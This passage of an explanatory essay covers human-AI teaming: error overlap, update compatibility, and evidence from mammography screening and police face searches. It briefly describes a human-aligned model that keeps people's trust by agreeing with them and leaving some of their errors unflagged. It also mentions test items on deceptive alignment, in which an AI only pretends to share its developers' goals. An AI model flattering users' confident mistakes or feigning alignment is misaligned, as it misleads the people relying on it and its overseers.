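The simulated person was 65.1% accurate alone. Switching gave the best team, but the two models without the person were 7.5 percentage points more accurate, so the team did not achieve complementarity. Switching would make sense here only if a person had to make the final decision. The researchers had also stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute.

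The results for the single models are more relevant to this choice. The aligned and complementary models were almost equally accurate alone, but the team with the complementary model was 9 points more accurate. The team with the aligned model was less accurate than the person working unaided. This happened even though the simulation assumes that people penalise a model for contradicting them, which should favour the aligned model.

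The aligned model also reproduces people's confident mistakes. In the theory this does no harm, because confident people keep their answer regardless of the model's output. In practice, a confident person might look again when the model disagrees, but the aligned model is designed to avoid such disagreements. If real people take its agreement as confirmation, the system will preserve their trust by leaving unflagged some errors that it could have flagged.

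### Updates that add unexpected errors

People who work with a model learn over time where it tends to fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits this experience. An update can make a model more accurate and still be incompatible if it adds errors on cases the old version got right.

Suppose the team with the low-overlap model gets 867 images right, and an update raises the number the model gets right alone from 850 to 860. The update corrects 40 old errors, all on images that the reviewer would have got right alone, but adds 30 new errors on images that both used to get right. The reviewer was already catching half of the old errors, so correcting them adds only 20 right answers to the team's total. If the reviewer has learned not to check the kind of image where the new errors occur, and catches none of them, the team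 loses 30 right answers. Its total drops to 857 even though the model has improved. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch at least a third of the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose adding a penalty to the training objective for each new error. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate, and the developer can choose the balance.

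Updates are probably riskier with a model whose errors overlap little with people's. Reviewers have to learn from experience where such a model fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. With a human-like model, they can predict failures from which images they find hard themselves, although they are also least able to correct the model on those images. A customer who can't retrain the model can still run the old and new versions on the same labelled images, list the new errors and show examples to the reviewers before the change.

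### The measurement that decides

The choice depends on how many final answers reviewers get right with each model, or on the total harm from their errors if some errors are worse than others. Measuring this requires testing real reviewers with both models, using the answer-first procedure on labelled images. Neither κ nor a survey of how much people trust each model can settle the choice.

Each person in the test should work with only one model, and for long enough to see it make obvious mistakes, because a short test would miss any loss of trust those mistakes cause. The model should also make errors as often in the test as it does in real work, because people who see errors unusually often may become more suspicious than they would be on the job.

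A lead of 17 right answers in 1,000 is hard to detect. If each model gets its own 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference is about ±30. Using the same images for both models removes differences in image difficulty and could at best reduce the margin to about ±16, if people's first answers are also the same in both groups.

Measuring the catch and uptake rates separately can decide between the models with less data. The 91 images that only the person gets right are enough to measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 10 points, and so to distinguish it clearly from the 31% at which the low-overlap model loses its lead. The 141 images that only the model gets right are enough to distinguish an uptake rate of 80% from the break-even rate of 68%. The human-like model's catch rate will be much less certain because it is based on only 33 images, but an error of 17 points in that rate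 would change that model's total by only about six images.

Counting the cells separately for each kind of image also helps. In the text tests by Shi and colleagues, people were right where the model was wrong relatively often on items about deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. On items about bias and fairness, the model was often right where people were wrong. If kinds of images differ in the same way, a team may do best with the low-overlap model for some and no human review for others.

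## Checking the team in use: breast screening and face identification

A test on labelled images measures how a reviewer and a model perform under test conditions. In daily work, errors may be rarer, the correct answer may not be known for years, and other people may overrule the reviewer. Breast screening and police face searches show how much these differences can change the result.

### Two radiologists and a panel

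Many screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. If either radiologist finds a mammogram suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

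Double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan, already relies on error diversity. In Norway, one of the two had scored the scan as negative in 23% of screen-detected cancers, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

A model can replace one of the two radiologists, serve as a third reader, or be used to select which scans need a second reader. If it replaces one, its errors may differ more from the remaining radiologist's than a second radiologist's would, but people on the panel still decide what to do when the two disagree.

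The panel's decisions also affect what researchers can learn about errors. Doctors confirm a cancer with a biopsy, which normally follows a recall. If the panel dismisses a correct flag, the flag looks like a false alarm until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Cancers found between screenings are called interval cancers, and studies need years of follow-up to count them.

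### The Swedish trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with a model. The model sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

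| | With the model | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with the model detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. It was also followed by 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which met the trial's standard of ruling out a 20% increase.

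The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, numbered about 82 with the model and 93 without it. The model's group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never have caused symptoms.

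Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of two complete workflows, including any errors that radiologists failed to notice. But the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from error diversity. The model may have flagged cancers that radiologists would have missed, or its risk scores may have led them to look more closely at the right scans. Separating these effects would require each radiologist's unaided answer on the same scans. The trial also had no group in which the model worked alone, so it doesn't test for complementarity.

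### Cancers that only one partner finds

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, recorded the radiologists' and the model's answers separately for 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the model's result, and a flag from any of the three sent the scan to the panel. Screening found 115 cancers. The model and at least one radiologist flagged 92 of them, only the model flagged 10, and only the radiologists flagged 13. The number that all three missed is unknown, because the study didn't follow the women for long enough.

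Nine of the ten cancers that only the model found were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. But the 13 that the model missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The model was especially good at finding lobular cancers. It detected 13 of 14, while the average radiologist detected 7.

Finding the ten extra cancers also required the panel to discuss 2,264 scans instead of 1,403, or about 86 extra scans for each extra cancer. If the model had replaced one radiologist, the team would have found about 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for the two radiologists, but that difference was not statistically significant.

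A much larger Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, set a model's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist. Across 249,402 screenings, the model flagged 1,292 cancers and the first radiologists flagged 1,291. But the model flagged more interval cancers (126, compared with 39 for the radiologists) and 86 fewer of the cancers found at screening.

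Some of the difference comes from how the study defines these groups. A cancer counts as found at screening only if the radiologists' workflow caught it, and as an interval cancer only if that workflow missed it, which favours the radiologists in the first group and the model in the second. The first radiologists flagged 39 interval cancers that the workflow still went on to miss, so a panel might also have failed to act on the 126 that the model flagged.

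### What panels do with the model's flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this stage on past scans from two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They replaced the second reader's decisions with a Google model's. Two-person panels drawn from 22 readers then settled the cases that needed a panel, both for the original two radiologists and for the radiologist paired with the model. The table shows the share of cancers flagged before the panel met and the share the panel recalled.

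| Cancers | Two radiologists, before and after the panel | Radiologist and model, before and after the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |

Before the panel met, the radiologist and the model had flagged almost ten percentage points more of the cancers than the two radiologists had. After it met, the difference was only 1.2 points. An estimate based on the separate answers would therefore have been far higher than the workflow's actual gain.

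The panels overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer. But they also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so only about 4% of the flags they dismissed were for women with cancer. If the panels had been told to trust the model more, they would have caught some of these cancers but also recalled many women unnecessarily. The panels also dismissed most of the correct flags for interval cancers when both readers were human, so distrust of the model can't be the whole explanation.

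Some of the model's correct flags marked the wrong area. Experts had marked the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the model had highlighted only other areas. A panel that checked those areas and saw nothing suspicious had good reason to dismiss the flag. If a flag counts as correct only when it marks the right place, the model's own detection rate for interval cancers falls from 27% to 16%. A team that fills in the four cells from yes-or-no answers alone would therefore overestimate what the model can contribute.

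Radiologists may also want stronger evidence before acting on a model's flag than on a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women. Panels recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the model and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the model had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. The researchers suspect that radiologists underestimate the model, but add that the model may flag signs that are less obvious to people. They had not yet followed up the flagged women whom the panels did not recall.

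Telling readers where an opinion came from can also change how they treat it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers saw areas marked by either a radiologist or a model. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew which had marked the areas, and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also more likely to correct the model's errors than a radiologist's, mostly by rejecting false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 of the model's correct flags. More than a third of the women studied had cancer, so the readers may have behaved differently than they would in ordinary screening.

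The system that Eisemann and colleagues studied shows its warning only after the radiologist has judged a scan normal, so it records the person's answer first. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. The 1,156 rejected warnings matter just as much for judging the team, but follow-up is needed to measure how many of them were correct.

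The same system labels some scans as normal before the radiologist opens them, which could make radiologists less careful. Among scans with this label, 20 cancers were found in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of the two radiologists used the system, and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither did. But the radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of scans may not be comparable.

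### Face searches return look-alikes

When police search for a suspect's face, a program compares one photograph with a large database and returns the most similar faces. Suppose the program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. A search of a million photographs would produce about ten false candidates, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The program selects these people because they resemble the suspect, so a person will probably find them hard to reject too.

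Ordinary tests of face matching can therefore make human review look too reliable. In the test by Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues, people rejected almost all of the networks' false matches, but those came from a fixed set of pairs. A false match that is the closest face among millions would usually be much harder to reject, and a larger database makes it harder still.

A witness may not provide an independent check either. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties organisation, describes cases in which police put the program's candidate in a photo line-up with five other people. The candidate is likely to look more like the suspect than the others do, so an error by the program makes the witness more likely to pick the same wrong person. In Detroit, these combined errors contributed to the arrests of Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams.

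The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, while the ACLU of Georgia counts at least fourteen. Neither count is enough to calculate how often investigators catch false candidates, because that also requires the number they rejected. Some wrongful arrests may also never have become public.

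In these cases, other evidence could often have exposed the error. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, examined eight arrests and concluded that basic steps such as checking alibis would probably have cleared most of the suspects. One police report had called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". Biometric Update reports that, of the 23 police departments the Post found with detailed records of their searches, 15 had made arrests without independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

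In a Florida case, a facial recognition program gave a "93 percent match" for a man who lived about 300 miles from the scene, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Such a score is the program's measure of how similar two faces are. It doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that they belong to the same person, because that chance also depends on how many similar-looking people the program searched and whether the suspect was among them.

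A written rule that face matches are only leads may not be enough to prevent arrests based on a match alone. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man's lawsuit proceed against a detective over an arrest that allegedly relied only on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the detective's department already had such a rule. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

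For a police department, the most useful second check may therefore be evidence unrelated to the face, such as location records, height or tattoos. An examiner who compares the photographs can still help, but should do so without seeing the program's score or ranking.

### When reviewers take on the model's mistakes

Working with a model can also change how people judge images without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated model gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on those with a 40/60 mix.

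In one experiment, people who saw the advice misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers switched the model off, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. In another experiment, the error rate barely fell when the advice stopped, from 37% to 33%. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the advice appeared.

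Vicente and Matute tested a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Some participants read a short warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. After the model was switched off, they misclassified about 14% of the samples on which it had always been wrong, compared with about 28% for those who had not read the warning. In another experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors overall than people who had never received advice from the model.

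These participants were students and online workers who briefly did an artificial task, and the model's error was unusually consistent. Experienced radiologists may resist such errors better, but they also work with the same model for years. The 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions.

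In the running example, suppose the reviewer starts making the model's mistake on 18 of the 91 images that only the reviewer used to get right. The reviewer's unaided score falls from 800 to 782, κ rises from 0.2 to 0.29, and the ceiling drops from 94.1% to 92.3%. The reviewer and the model now disagree on 214 images instead of 232, which a manager might mistake for an improvement.

The catch rate might not reveal the problem because it covers only images that the reviewer gets right alone, so the 18 images drop out of the calculation. To detect the change, a team has to compare the reviewer's unaided answers with answers recorded before the team started using the model.

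### A checking procedure

1. Before introducing the model, have each reviewer judge a set of cases with known answers, and keep the results as a baseline.
2. In daily use, record the reviewer's answer before showing the model's on a random sample of cases. Also record the final decision and who made it.
3. Follow up the sampled cases until the truth is known, including those that nobody flagged and those where a panel dismissed a flag.
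4. Fill in the four cells and calculate the catch and uptake rates. Do this separately for cases with and without the condition, and check whether each partner marked the right place.
5. Repeat the calculation for each subgroup that might matter, such as camera type, breast density or age.
6. Insert cases in which the model's answer is known to be wrong, and count how many the reviewer catches.
7. Repeat the baseline test at intervals without the model, using new cases of similar difficulty.
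8. After every model update, run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, then measure the catch and uptake rates again.

Random sampling alone would take too long in breast screening. Among 15,356 women in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the radiologists found 13 cancers that the model missed. At that rate, a programme would have to screen about 107,000 women to collect 91 such cases, the number in the running example. The programme could reach that number much sooner by inserting cases.

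The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones and be rare enough not to change how reviewers work. They should include both missed cases and false alarms, and the team must remove them before they affect a patient or suspect. For face searches, the most important test uses a person who is not in the database, so every candidate is wrong. Telling reviewers the right answer after each inserted case also gives them feedback.

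Results for subgroups will often be uncertain. In the London study, the share of cancers detected on images from Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower for the workflow with the model than for the two radiologists. There were only 35 cancers in this subgroup, and the confidence interval reached zero. Still, Siemens images made up 0.9% of the model's training data, so a centre that uses these machines has good reason to collect more cases.

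Overall accuracy also doesn't show which cases an update has changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial model on the same Norwegian mammograms. The old version gave its highest risk score to 90 of 200 interval cancers, and the new one to 89. But 24 cancers lost the highest score and 23 others gained it, so agreement between the two versions on these cancers was only κ = 0.52.
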